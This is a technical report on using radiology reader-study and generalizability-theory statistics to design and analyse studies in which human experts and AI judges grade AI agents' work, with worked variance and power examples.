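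Consistent readers may still apply a different standard from other experts. In *A VISION Substudy of Reader Agreement on 68Ga-PSMA-11 PET/CT Scan Interpretation*, three readers judged whether patients' scans qualified them for a radioactive prostate-cancer drug. When they reread 20 scans, they repeated their own decisions on 18, 18 and 19 of them. But the original trial had excluded 20 to 24 percent of the patients each reader would have admitted. Agreement rates cannot show whether the readers were too lenient or the trial too strict.

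### When the reference changes with the reader

Olayinka examines how often a fixed AI system would agree with a new reader similar to those in the data, without combining the readers' answers into a single truth. Five readers had marked cell nuclei in breast-cancer images, first without help and later with suggestions from a different algorithm. The analysis covers 1,144 possible nuclei from five patients.

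Readers agreed with the AI 54.7 percent of the time, both with and without its suggestions on the screen. But in 1,018 of the 5,188 comparable pairs of readings, or 19.6 percent, the reader switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the AI. In 515 of those pairs the reader agreed with the AI only when the suggestions were shown, and in 503 only when they were not. McNemar's test would compare 515 with 503 and show almost no difference. The suggestions did not necessarily cause the switches, because the readings with suggestions always came later.

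Even the 54.7 percent agreement is only slightly above chance. The AI's answer was yes for 52 percent of the possible nuclei and the readers' was yes for 83 percent, so unrelated answers would have matched about 51 percent of the time.

The estimate for a new reader also depended on the assumptions. It was 53 percent in a model of the readers alone and 58 percent in one that assumed the AI and the readers found the same nuclei hard to detect. Leaving out one patient at a time, or varying how strongly the AI's decisions tracked the readers', gave estimates from 41 to 65 percent. The estimated difference between the two conditions stayed within about 1 percentage point of zero in all of these analyses. Comparisons can therefore be more stable than absolute levels when the reference is uncertain. Olayinka's simulations show that this does not hold if the link between the AI's decisions and the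 readers' differs between conditions, as it might when readers see the AI's suggestions.

### Interchangeable but wrong

The statistician Jeffrey Blume warns in slides for a radiology workshop that "agreement does not imply accuracy or truth." If every pathologist scored 10 points too low with both the microscope and the screen, all four limits of agreement would stay the same, because the error cancels in every difference. Evidence of interchangeability is most useful when doctors already trust the old test and the new one is cheaper or faster.

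Agreement with an old test is a poor guide to whether a new test is better, because correcting the old test's mistakes counts as disagreement. Suppose the old test gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 percent of cases and the new one in 95 percent. The two can agree on at most 85 percent of cases, while a new test that made exactly the same errors as the old one would agree with it on every case. Showing which new test is more accurate requires outside evidence, such as a biopsy or the patients' later outcomes.

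## How experts grade AI agents in 2025 and 2026

AI agents often produce work, such as legal memos, sales presentations or videos, that can't be checked against an independent answer, so developers pay professionals to judge it. Like radiology studies, these grading studies have readers, cases and tests, although their investigators rarely use those words.

### An hour or more per reading

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI tested seven AI models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals based the tasks on their own work, and half of the tasks would take a professional at least five hours. Graders from each task's occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The main result for each model was how often graders preferred its work to a professional's.

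Each model did every task three times, and three different people graded each product, for a total of nine grades per task and 1,980 per model. At an hour per grade, grading one model would take about a year of full-time work, though graders who ranked several products at once would have needed less time. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, matched or beat the professional 47.6 percent of the time.

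In radiology's terms, the models are the tests, the tasks are the cases and the graders are the readers. If a grade is 1 when the grader prefers the AI's product, ½ for a tie and 0 when the grader prefers the professional's, the figure of merit is a mean, so an analyst could use the grades directly without the jackknife. Because only nurses grade nursing tasks and only lawyers grade legal ones, the readers and cases fall into groups, as in the grouped designs that save radiologists' time.

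The blinding was imperfect because, although Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself. Radiologists can usually tell film from a digital image too, but graders may have stronger opinions about AI companies than radiologists have about film. If all the graders favored or disliked the same company, adding more graders would not remove that bias.

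*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer graders, but each did much more grading. Two AI systems each wrote plans and code for testing 20 AI agents under two sets of instructions, producing 40 pairs to compare. Three experts judged every pair on five criteria without knowing which system had written which plan and code. After two hours of training, they spent an average of 68 minutes per pair, or about 45 hours each. This is a fully crossed design, although the experts judged AI-written evaluations rather than complete records of agents at work.

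### How far graders agree

Pairs of human GDPval graders agreed on the same product 70.8 percent of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with a human grader 65.7 percent of the time. Both rates count half an agreement when only one of the two graders called a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the automated grader as only 5 percent below human agreement, but that comparison ignores agreement by chance. When a model is about as good as the professional, unrelated grades would agree about half the time. If chance agreement is 50 percent, human graders get 42 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the automated grader gets 31 percent.

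Chance also helps explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. If every grader prefers the professional's work in nine cases out of ten, two graders will agree 82 percent of the time by chance alone. Most other studies therefore report *kappa*, which corrects for chance and uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

Zhou and colleagues report a kappa of 0.923 for their three experts. Kappa was lowest, at 0.70, for the criterion of how faithfully the code followed the plan. They attribute this low value to the subjectivity of the question, but the experts gave the same answer 95 percent of the time. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates, because chance alone would then produce most of the agreement.

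Zhou and colleagues report that the experts disagreed about the overall winner in eight of the 40 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the published agreement rates. Those rates imply at most eight disagreements across the 200 questions (40 pairs judged on five criteria). Both figures can be right only if each disagreement fell in a different pair and changed its winner. The eight may instead be all the pairs with a disagreement on any criterion.

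Agreement was much lower when graders had to follow an agent through a whole episode. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected two grades for each of 106 episodes in which an agent used a web browser. Graders judged the outcome (whether the user got what they wanted) and the process (how well the agent worked given the obstacles it met). An agent that finds the right product but cannot get past a login page succeeds on process and fails on outcome. Graders agreed on the outcome in 79.6 percent of episodes (kappa 0.57) and on the process in 72.8 percent (kappa 0.45).

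Some of the disagreement came from oversights. After the graders had given their own verdicts, Rosset and colleagues showed them an AI grader's verdict and reasoning. The graders changed 16.6 percent of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure, after the AI pointed out a mistake they had missed. A mistake in a long series of screenshots may be like a fracture on an X-ray, easy to miss but hard to dispute. But the study used a sequential design in which graders always saw the AI's verdict second, so automation bias or simply looking again could also have changed their grades.

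The kappa between the AI and the human graders rose from 0.39 to 0.63 once the humans had seen the AI's verdict. Reporting only the second figure would make the AI look much more reliable. The humans' agreement with each other rose only from 79.6 to 82.5 percent, and their kappa fell slightly because they now gave more failing verdicts.

Experts can agree closely when they judge an agent's process. In *ClawTrack* (2026), three experts scored 50 individual steps from 25 agent tasks and reached a kappa of 0.874. A single step is much easier to judge than a whole episode, but a grader who sees only that step may not know whether it caused problems later.

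Graders agree much less on matters of taste. In *FACT* (2026), graders of videos edited by AI agents reached an alpha of only about 0.35, which the paper attributes to diverse preferences. If that is right, better instructions would not help much. The investigator would need more graders, because customers' tastes presumably differ as much as graders' do.

| Study | What the experts judged | Who judged what | Agreement |
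|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Finished work | Three people from the occupation per product | 71% before correcting for chance |
| Zhou and colleagues | AI-written evaluation plans and code | The same three people for all 40 pairs | Kappa 0.92 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Web-browsing episodes | Two people per episode | Kappa 0.57 for outcome, 0.45 for process |
| *ClawTrack* | Single steps of an episode | Three people for 50 steps | Kappa 0.87 |

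The definition of success can affect grades as much as the choice of graders. Rosset and colleagues asked an expert to recheck 30 web-agent episodes that an earlier project's annotators had marked as successes. Eight were failures under Rosset and colleagues' stricter definition. The earlier annotators had agreed with one another 89.3 percent of the time, so high agreement within one team did not mean that another team would reach the same verdicts.

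### What the published statistics leave out

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI chatbots on 32 difficult medical cases, most of them with X-rays or scans. An orthopaedic surgeon graded all 224 answers and 19 physicians reviewed the grades. The chatbots passed 21.0 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 16.2 to 26.8 percent. That interval assumes 224 independent answers, but the answers came from only 32 cases, and all seven chatbots failed the same eleven cases.

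The published figures allow a rough correction. Two chatbots received the same verdict on 74.4 percent of cases, compared with 66.8 percent if their failures had been unrelated. This implies a correlation of about 0.23 between verdicts on the same case. With seven answers per case, the variance of the pass rate is 1 + 6 × 0.23 = 2.4 times as large, and the interval runs from about 14 to 30 percent.

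Sharma and colleagues compared one chatbot with another using McNemar's test on the shared cases, which avoids this mistake. But the test doesn't measure how another surgeon would have graded. The final grades can't show this either, because the reviewers settled their disagreements to produce a single verdict per answer. Settling disagreements improves a reference standard, but it removes the information needed to estimate differences between graders. Keeping the original independent grades as well would preserve that information.

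Other investigators treat the graders as fixed without saying so. In *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025), people graded AI models' answers to 70 questions, and the investigators calculated confidence intervals by resampling the scores 10,000 times. These intervals, like the fixed-reader intervals that some radiologists publish, account for the choice of questions but not the choice of graders.

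Patwardhan and colleagues did roughly the reverse for their agreement rates, resampling the grades within each product and keeping the tasks fixed. Their intervals therefore do not show how much agreement might change with other tasks. The method also treats any grader who judged several products as a new person each time, so it misses habits the grader carried from one product to the next.

An agreement coefficient cannot cover the uncertainty that the main analysis left out, though many investigators report one beside their main result as if it did. Zhou and colleagues found that experts preferred their system in 79.5 percent of 200 judgments, ten for each of 20 agents. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if the judgments were independent, and about 18 points if all ten judgments for each agent always went the same way. The true margin probably lies between the two. A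 kappa of 0.923 suggests that replacing the graders with similar ones would change little, but it does not measure how much the result would change with 20 other agents.

A low coefficient is just as hard to interpret. Two graders may disagree because one is stricter overall, a difference that cancels out when both grade the same two agents and the agents are compared. They may also disagree because each prefers a different agent. That disagreement remains in the comparison, and the test-by-reader variance measures it. Kappa for individual grades mixes the two kinds of disagreement.

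As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz, Obuchowski–Rockette or Gallas analyses to experts who grade AI agents' work. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, a September 2026 study of mammograms, comes close in method. AI models and three radiologists read the same images, and the study compared their AUCs using a version of DeLong's method, but the radiologists did not grade the models' output.

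Suitable data may already exist. Rosset and colleagues say they are releasing their human labels, and *LH-Bench* (2026) includes experts' annotations and paired preferences for agents that write web pages from designs or produce course material. The 183 course chapters come from only 41 courses, so an analyst would have to treat chapters from the same course as related.

### Generalizability theory

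Educational researchers faced a similar problem with exams in which several people mark several pieces of work by each student. Their standard method, *generalizability theory*, dates from a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach and colleagues. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, then predicts how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of tasks and raters. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual coefficient for *n*ᵢ tasks and *n*ᵣ raters, if every rater marks every student's work on every task:

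$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{p}}{\sigma^2_{p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pi}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pr}}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pir}}{n_i n_r}}$$

Here σ²_p is the variance of students' true ability. The other terms measure how much a student's standing depends on the task (σ²_pi), the rater (σ²_pr) and everything else (σ²_pir).

If we replace the students with agents, the last three terms become the test-by-case, test-by-reader and remaining variances of the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz model. In that model, the variance of the difference between two tests is twice the sum of these terms. Generalizability theory and the radiology analyses therefore measure the same uncertainty. Radiologists use it to judge whether the difference between two particular tests is larger than chance would produce, whereas educational researchers use it to judge how well scores separate the members of a population.

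The coefficient therefore depends on which agents are in the study. Suppose the three error terms add up to 0.01. If the agents' true average grades have a variance of 0.04, the coefficient is 0.80. If the agents are closer in quality and the variance is 0.01, the coefficient falls to 0.50, although the grading is just as precise.

With the usual estimates, the coefficient equals 1 − 1/F, where F is the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz ratio for new readers and new cases. Van Dyke's F of 4.46 gives a relatively high coefficient of 0.78, but her p-value was 0.0517. With only two tests, the estimate of how much tests differ is very uncertain, and the coefficient alone does not reflect that uncertainty. Someone choosing between two agents should therefore report the difference and its confidence interval. Generalizability theory is a more natural choice for ranking 30 agents.

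In the planning step of generalizability theory, called a "decision study", analysts look for a design that reaches a target coefficient, whereas with the radiology tools they look for one with enough power to detect a stated difference. Decision studies can more easily include other sources of variation, such as the day of grading or the wording of the instructions. They use scores for individual pieces of work, so they suit mean grades but can handle the AUC only if the analyst first converts it into pseudovalues.

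In education, students' results often depend heavily on which tasks they get, so a reliable score requires many tasks. Agents may well have the same problem, in which case grading more tasks would help much more than sending the same five episodes to more graders.

### AI graders as substitute readers

Many investigators use AI graders in place of experts because they are cheap enough to judge every case several times. In *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026), the readers are copies of Claude Opus 5.5, which compared AI-written reports on 1,000 pairs of brain scans with a radiologist's originals. A different copy regraded a random 10 percent, and the two gave the same score 80 to 86 percent of the time. This agreement shows how consistent one model is with itself, but not whether another model or a radiologist would give similar scores.

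*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses invented data to show that agreement between repeated runs can be a misleading check on AI graders. Three AI models grade 120 short texts, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination. Krippendorff's alpha between runs is 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability coefficient for a single grade is only 0.74 when the choice of model and wording is counted as a source of error.

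| Wordings × models × runs | Grades per text | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Grading with the same model five times adds little, because every run has the same biases. Three different models give better results with fewer grades. For the same reason, a radiology study gains more from adding radiologists than from having one of them read every case again.

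In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reports a test in which three AI models judged whether 141 chatbot answers were safe. Differences among the judges, alone or in combination with the answer or the wording of the instructions, made up 73 percent of the variance. Across Messing's safety and political-ideology data, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones. Grading more answers does not remove the error that comes from the judges.

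Radiologists in a study represent other radiologists, but it is less clear what population a panel of AI judges represents, since three commercial models are hardly a random sample. Messing treats the models as fixed but still includes their differences in the confidence interval. Kishore lets the investigator choose whether to treat them as fixed. Treating the three models as fixed raises the coefficient for the largest panel in the table from 0.93 to 0.98, but the conclusion then covers only those models. Three models are too few to support a conclusion about other models. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance in the models' strictness is 0.077, with a 95 percent interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

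AI judges can differ much more in strictness than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models mark student essays three times each. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points. On a separate set of English essays, the gap between models was 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent.

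An AI judge's strictness cancels out if the same judge grades both agents, but newer versions of a judge often replace older ones. Sunkavalli found that switching versions changed the average mark by up to 133 points. If a company graded one agent in March and another in June, and its AI judge had changed in between, the comparison would be like a radiology study that used different readers for each test. Sunkavalli suggests having the judge regularly re-mark a fixed set of essays. Re-marking a set of 20 revealed four of the five version changes in the study.

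Using many AI judges does not protect against errors they share. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all three models, and the reliability coefficients did not reveal it because the models agreed with one another. Self-preference is another risk. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their automated grader, which runs on an OpenAI model, agreed less with people when it graded OpenAI's stronger models.

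Human raters are sometimes more reliable than AI raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found a reliability coefficient of 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters, with two tasks and two raters in each case.

Investigators often decide that an AI can replace people because it agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another. This comparison is unfair when the AI is compared with the average of several experts, because an average is less erratic than one person's scores and so easier to agree with. If experts' scores correlate at 0.80 with one another, each would correlate at about 0.86 with the average of three others. *ClawTrack* concludes that its AI judge performs comparably to an individual expert, based on a kappa of 0.851 between the judge and the average of three experts and 0.874 among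 the experts themselves.

### Combining a few human grades with many AI grades

Investigators can also use AI grades without trusting them. An AI grades all *N* pieces of work, experts grade a random *n* of them, and the difference between the two on the shared pieces corrects the AI's average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{mean AI grade}_{\text{ all } N} + \text{mean}(\text{human} - \text{AI})_{\text{ shared } n}$$

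If the AI's grades average 4.2 across 1,000 pieces of work, and average 0.3 points higher than the experts' grades on the 50 pieces both graded, the estimate of the experts' average grade for all 1,000 is 3.9. If the investigator chose those 50 pieces at random, bias in the AI's grades does not bias the estimate, but a poor AI grader makes it less precise.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human grades such a study needs. Suppose a study with human grades alone would need *n*\* of them, and ρ is the correlation between the human grades and the values predicted from the AI's grades. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives

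$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^* - \rho^2}$$

With *n*\* = 200, ρ² = 0.7 and 2,000 AI grades, the experts need to grade 65 pieces. Adding more AI grades would spare them at most five of those, because the minimum number of human grades is 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60. If ρ² were 0.2, the experts would need to grade 164 pieces.

Some current AI graders would save only a moderate amount of expert time. Rosset and colleagues' AI grader gave web-browsing episodes process scores that correlated with the human scores at 0.61, so ρ² is about 0.37 and the experts would need to grade 131 of the 2,000 episodes. In Sunkavalli's essay study, ρ² was between about 0.22 and 0.31. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers AI graders below 0.2 too poor to use.

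Arawjo has also built software, evalstats, that applies this kind of correction to nine common significance tests and requires at least 15 human grades. In his simulations, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive from an ordinary test on the AI's grades was highest when agreement between AI and humans was "almost perfect". Investigators therefore should not simply check agreement and then run such a test.

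Suppose two agents are equally good, but the AI grader gives one of them an extra 0.1 points because its answers are longer. If the difference between the agents' grades has a standard deviation of 1 from task to task, an ordinary test shows a false difference 17 percent of the time with 100 tasks and 52 percent of the time with 400. A more consistent grader also makes false differences more frequent, because less noise makes the small bias easier to detect. Such a bias would hardly affect the agreement coefficient.

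Like the grouped designs in radiology, these methods save expert time by leaving out readings according to a plan. The grouped designs make up for the missing readings with other experts' readings of other cases, while Kim and Arawjo use AI grades. The AI grades help predict what the human graders would have said, rather than counting towards the result as another reader's opinion.

But Kim's formula takes the human grade as the gold standard and has no term for differences between graders. In the example from the start of the report, a single reading had a variance of 0.16, of which differences in readers' skill contributed 0.002. With those figures, a study equivalent to 200 human grades should have a variance of 0.16/200 = 0.0008. If one person supplied all the human grades, that person's skill would add as much as 0.002 to the variance, nearly doubling the standard error from 0.028 to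 0.053. Dividing the same grades among five people would reduce the addition to 0.0004.

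## Fitting the reader-study model to agent episodes

People who hire experts to grade AI agents may want to know whether support such as a checklist or an AI reviewer's notes makes the graders more accurate, or which of two agents does better work. The radiology methods can help with both questions, but a case is an episode when studying the first and a task when studying the second.

| | Support study | Agent comparison |
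|---|---|---|
| Question | Which support makes graders more accurate? | Which agent does better work? |
| Case | An episode | A task |
| Tests | Grading with and without the support | The two agents |
| What a grader reads for each case | The same episode under both conditions | One episode from each agent |
| Known right answer | Needed | Not needed |
| Figure of merit | AUC, or sensitivity and specificity | Mean grade |

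Counting episodes as cases when comparing agents means treating two attempts at the same task as unrelated, which loses the precision that comes from pairing them. Nobody appears to have published either kind of analysis, so what follows is inferred from the two literatures.

### Testing whether support helps graders

A support study has nearly the same design as a radiology study of AI assistance. Suppose eight engineers look for serious mistakes in 60 coding episodes, half of which contain one. Each engineer rates every episode from 0 (surely sound) to 100 (surely flawed), with and without an AI reviewer's notes. The figure of merit is each engineer's AUC, and the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis needs no change.

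An engineer who suspects a flawed episode for the wrong reason still gets credit under the AUC. This is more likely in long transcripts, and average transcript length ranged from 34 to 356 events across the 20 agents that Zhou and colleagues collected. Radiologists have the same problem when they search for lesions, and they have developed figures of merit that require the reader to mark the right place. An investigator could likewise ask graders to mark the faulty step and calculate the sample size with Hillis and Schartz's program, which supports these measures.

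Memory is a bigger problem in grading agent episodes than in radiology, where, as Mallett and colleagues note, readers often wait at least a month before seeing a case again. A grader who spends an hour following an agent as it repairs a program, and finds the mistake, may well remember it for much longer than a month.

Each engineer could instead read each episode only once, so the study would need no washout. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, call this the counterbalanced design. Half the engineers read episodes 1–30 with the notes and 31–60 without them, and the other half do the reverse. Every engineer works under both conditions, and every episode appears under both.

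If the figure of merit is the share of correct verdicts, the variance of the estimated benefit is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2_{TR}}{r} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{TC}}{c} + \frac{4(\sigma^2_{RC} + \sigma^2_{TRC})}{r\,c}$$

for *r* graders and *c* episodes. The test-by-reader variance, σ²_TR, measures how much the benefit differs between graders, and the test-by-case variance, σ²_TC, how much it differs between episodes. The reader-by-case variance, σ²_RC, arises because some episodes suit some graders. It would cancel if the same grader read the episode under both conditions, but here it remains. σ²_TRC covers everything else, including a grader's inconsistency.

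The counterbalanced design, in which each grader reads each episode once, covers twice as many episodes in the same reading time. For a fixed number of readings, it is more precise whenever *r*σ²_TC is larger than 2σ²_RC. As an example, suppose there are eight graders and 480 readings, with invented variances of 0.001 for σ²_TR, 0.01 for σ²_TC, 0.03 for σ²_RC and 0.10 for σ²_TRC. Reading 30 episodes twice then gives a standard error of 0.042, and reading 60 episodes once gives 0.041. The main drawback of avoiding memory effects this way is having to find another 30 episodes whose flaws are known.

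A grader who reads the same episode twice may remember it, even if each grader has a separate set of episodes. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 radiologists each read 30 of 480 prostate scans twice, once with AI and once without, four weeks apart. A sequential design would take less time, but some of the benefit attributed to AI could then come from the second look.

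### Where the known flaws come from

An investigator can plant a flaw by editing a transcript, but an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. If the investigator replaces a correct total at step 40 with a wrong one, the later steps will still use the correct total, and an attentive grader may notice the mismatch instead of the mistake. It is better to put the wrong number in a file the agent reads, or to instruct the agent to make the mistake, so that the rest of the episode follows from it. Even then, the study only measures how well graders find the kinds of mistake the investigator thought of.

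Natural flaws avoid this limitation if something other than a grader can establish them. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on jobs done with business software, awards points for each part of a job. In one episode, an agent recorded two expenses correctly and created three follow-up tasks but failed at a stage involving another program, earning 19 of 28 points. Such checks show which parts of the work are sound, but they do not cover judgments such as whether a conclusion goes beyond the evidence.

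For those, the investigator needs a panel. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) used the majority view of experts on 60 reports to decide whether an agent had drawn a conclusion or recommended an action that it should have withheld. It then measured the sensitivity and specificity of three AI readers against that majority. Split decisions on the panel may reflect the difficulty of the question as much as the report itself. An investigator could analyse the unanimous cases separately, but that would remove many of the hard cases, where support might help most.

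Sound episodes, the counterpart of healthy patients, may also be scarce, because an episode with hundreds of steps almost always contains a wasted search or a clumsy command. If graders can count anything as a flaw, hardly any episodes will be left for the healthy group. Defining a flaw by its consequences, for instance as a mistake that makes the final product wrong, keeps both groups large enough to estimate an AUC.

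### Comparing two agents

In an agent comparison, the task takes the place of the patient. Two agents each produce an episode from the same task, just as two scanners each produce an image of the same patient. Unlike a radiologist's diagnosis, which is right or wrong, a grade is itself the outcome.

Each grade belongs to a single case, which makes the statistics simpler. Grades can be analyzed with conventional mixed models, which estimate several sources of variation at once. Stephen Hillis explains in the summary of a talk at the University of Iowa that these models can't be used for measures of reader performance such as the AUC.

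Let *Y*ᵢⱼₖ be the grade that grader *j* gives to agent *i*'s work on task *k*. Subtracting one agent's grade from the other's, for the same grader and task, removes the grader's strictness, the task's difficulty and any special liking the grader has for that task. The difference is

$$D_{jk} = (\tau_1-\tau_2) + \left[(\tau R)_{1j}-(\tau R)_{2j}\right] + \left[(\tau C)_{1k}-(\tau C)_{2k}\right] + \left[(\tau RC)_{1jk}-(\tau RC)_{2jk}\right]$$

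The first bracket is this grader's leaning towards one agent, the second is the advantage that this task gives one agent, and the third is everything else. Each bracket is the difference between two independent effects with the same variance, so it has twice that variance. In a fully crossed study, the first bracket takes *r* independent values, the second takes *c* and the third takes *rc*. Averaging over all graders and tasks therefore gives the same expression as in the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz model:

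$$\text{variance of the difference} = 2\left[\frac{\sigma^2_{TR}}{r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{TC}}{c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{TRC}}{r\,c}\right]$$

More graders reduce the first and last terms, and more tasks reduce the second and last.

Cancelling out differences in reviewers' strictness is valuable. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) studied how people scored recordings of an AI agent's interviews. The fortnight in which an interview took place explained 1.4 percent of the variance in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2 percent. Two reviewers differed in strictness by 0.77 standard deviations on average, while the agent's average score typically moved by only 0.20 from one fortnight to the next. If one reviewer had graded the old version of the agent and another the new version, the difference in strictness would have obscured any improvement.

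When both reviewers grade both versions, most of the difference between the reviewers cancels. Some remains because that difference ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across fortnights, more than chance alone would explain (p = 0.01). The part of the difference that changes from version to version is test-by-reader variation.

The investigator also has to decide what "the agent" includes. An AI model needs a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools and runs it step by step. Messing counts a different harness as a different version of the prompt, so the variance due to prompts includes differences between harnesses. If a company will use its own harness, a comparison using the developers' harnesses may not predict the company's results.

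### Luck from one run to the next

An agent may produce different work each time it attempts the same task. Running it again on that task is equivalent to scanning the same patient twice in radiology. Petrick and colleagues write that studies with repeated scans have been less common in medical imaging, for example when they would expose the patient to more radiation. Running an agent again harms nobody and usually costs far less than an hour of an expert's time.

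If an agent has a lucky run, everyone who grades that episode gives it a higher grade than the agent usually deserves. More graders cannot average this out. In the formula, luck is therefore part of the test-by-case variance:

$$\sigma^2_{TC} = \sigma^2_{\text{lasting}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{m}$$

The first part reflects tasks that consistently suit one agent better than the other, and the second reflects luck. Here *m* is the number of runs per agent and task that every grader grades.

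The amount of luck differs greatly between agents and tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved ten, and had mixed results on 35. The variance within tasks was 34 percent of what it would be if every run had the same independent chance of success. With an overall success rate of 19.5 percent, σ²_run is 0.34 × 0.195 × 0.805 = 0.053. If two equally good agents with this much luck each attempted 40 tasks once, the difference between their success rates would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.053/40) = 0.05, even with perfect graders.

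In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each and got the same partial-credit score on every attempt for 48 of them. In *SaaS-Bench*, an agent earned 19 of 28 points on one run of a job and zero on another, although the software had been reset to the same state. *SaaS-Bench* presents that job as an example of high variation, so it isn't evidence of how much scores usually vary.

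An investigator who can have more episodes graded should normally add new tasks instead of repeating old ones, because new tasks average out both parts of σ²_TC. Messing tested this on a multiple-choice exam for AI models. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the error from a plan that used variance estimates to choose between new questions, new wordings and repeats. Agents on long tasks probably vary more between runs than models answering exam questions, so repeats may be somewhat more useful for agents.

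Repeated runs do help when the conclusion concerns a fixed set of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes work by Bjarnason and colleagues on 500 software-repair tasks. They calculated that detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about nine runs of the whole set, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. Nine runs produce 4,500 episodes for each agent, which is practical to grade with an automatic test but not with experts.

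*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) chooses the number of runs needed to reach a target reliability. If a single run has reliability ρ, the average of *n* runs has reliability *n*ρ/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), so reaching 0.8 takes 4(1 − ρ)/ρ runs, or four if ρ is 0.5. The calculation measures how precise each agent's average is on a given task, but not how well the result would hold on other tasks.

The investigator can sometimes reduce the effect of luck without more grading. If five graders work on the same tasks, each agent can attempt each task five times, and each grader can receive a different run. Luck then differs from grader to grader, so it averages over *rc* readings instead of *c* tasks. But no two graders judge the same episode, so when their scores differ, the investigator can't tell whether the graders disagree or the runs were different.

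### A worked example

Suppose graders score work from 0 to 1, the true difference between two agents is 0.10, and the budget allows 400 readings. The variances, which are invented, are σ²_TR = 0.001, σ²_TC = 0.04 and σ²_TRC = 0.03. The first implies that graders' true preferences for the better agent have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.001) = 0.045 around the average of 0.10. The second implies that the advantage a task gives one agent over the other has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.04) = 0.28.

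The table compares a fully crossed study with two studies in which each grader has a separate set of tasks. In all three, each grader grades both agents on every task they receive. As before, the noncentrality parameter λ is the squared ratio of the true difference to its standard error.

| | Five graders share 40 tasks | Five graders, 40 separate tasks each | Ten graders, 20 separate tasks each |
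|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in total | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Grader term | 0.001/5 = 0.00020 | 0.001/5 = 0.00020 | 0.001/10 = 0.00010 |
| Task term | 0.04/40 = 0.00100 | 0.04/200 = 0.00020 | 0.04/200 = 0.00020 |
| Remaining term | 0.03/200 = 0.00015 | 0.03/200 = 0.00015 | 0.03/200 = 0.00015 |
| Variance (twice the sum) | 0.0027 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |
| Standard error | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| λ | 3.7 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
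| Degrees of freedom | 60 | 4 | 9 |
| F needed for significance | 4.00 | 7.71 | 5.12 |
| Power | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

For the crossed study, the degrees of freedom come from Hillis's formula. Written in terms of these variances, it gives

$$df = (r-1)\left[\frac{\sigma^2_{TRC} + c\,\sigma^2_{TR} + r\,\sigma^2_{TC}}{\sigma^2_{TRC} + c\,\sigma^2_{TR}}\right]^2 = 4\left[\frac{0.27}{0.07}\right]^2 \approx 60$$

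When graders score separate tasks, their errors are independent. Each grader supplies one number, the average difference between the two agents, and the analysis is a paired t-test on these differences. With five or ten graders, the test has 4 or 9 degrees of freedom.

In the crossed study, three-quarters of the variance comes from having only 40 tasks, so even an unlimited number of graders could raise its power only to about 0.61. Five graders with separate tasks achieve 0.62. Using ten graders instead raises this to 0.84, mostly because the threshold for significance drops considerably, while the standard error barely changes.

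Adding tasks also takes less work than adding cases in radiology, where every additional patient needs a verified diagnosis. An agent comparison doesn't need right answers, so adding 160 tasks only requires writing them and running the agents on them.

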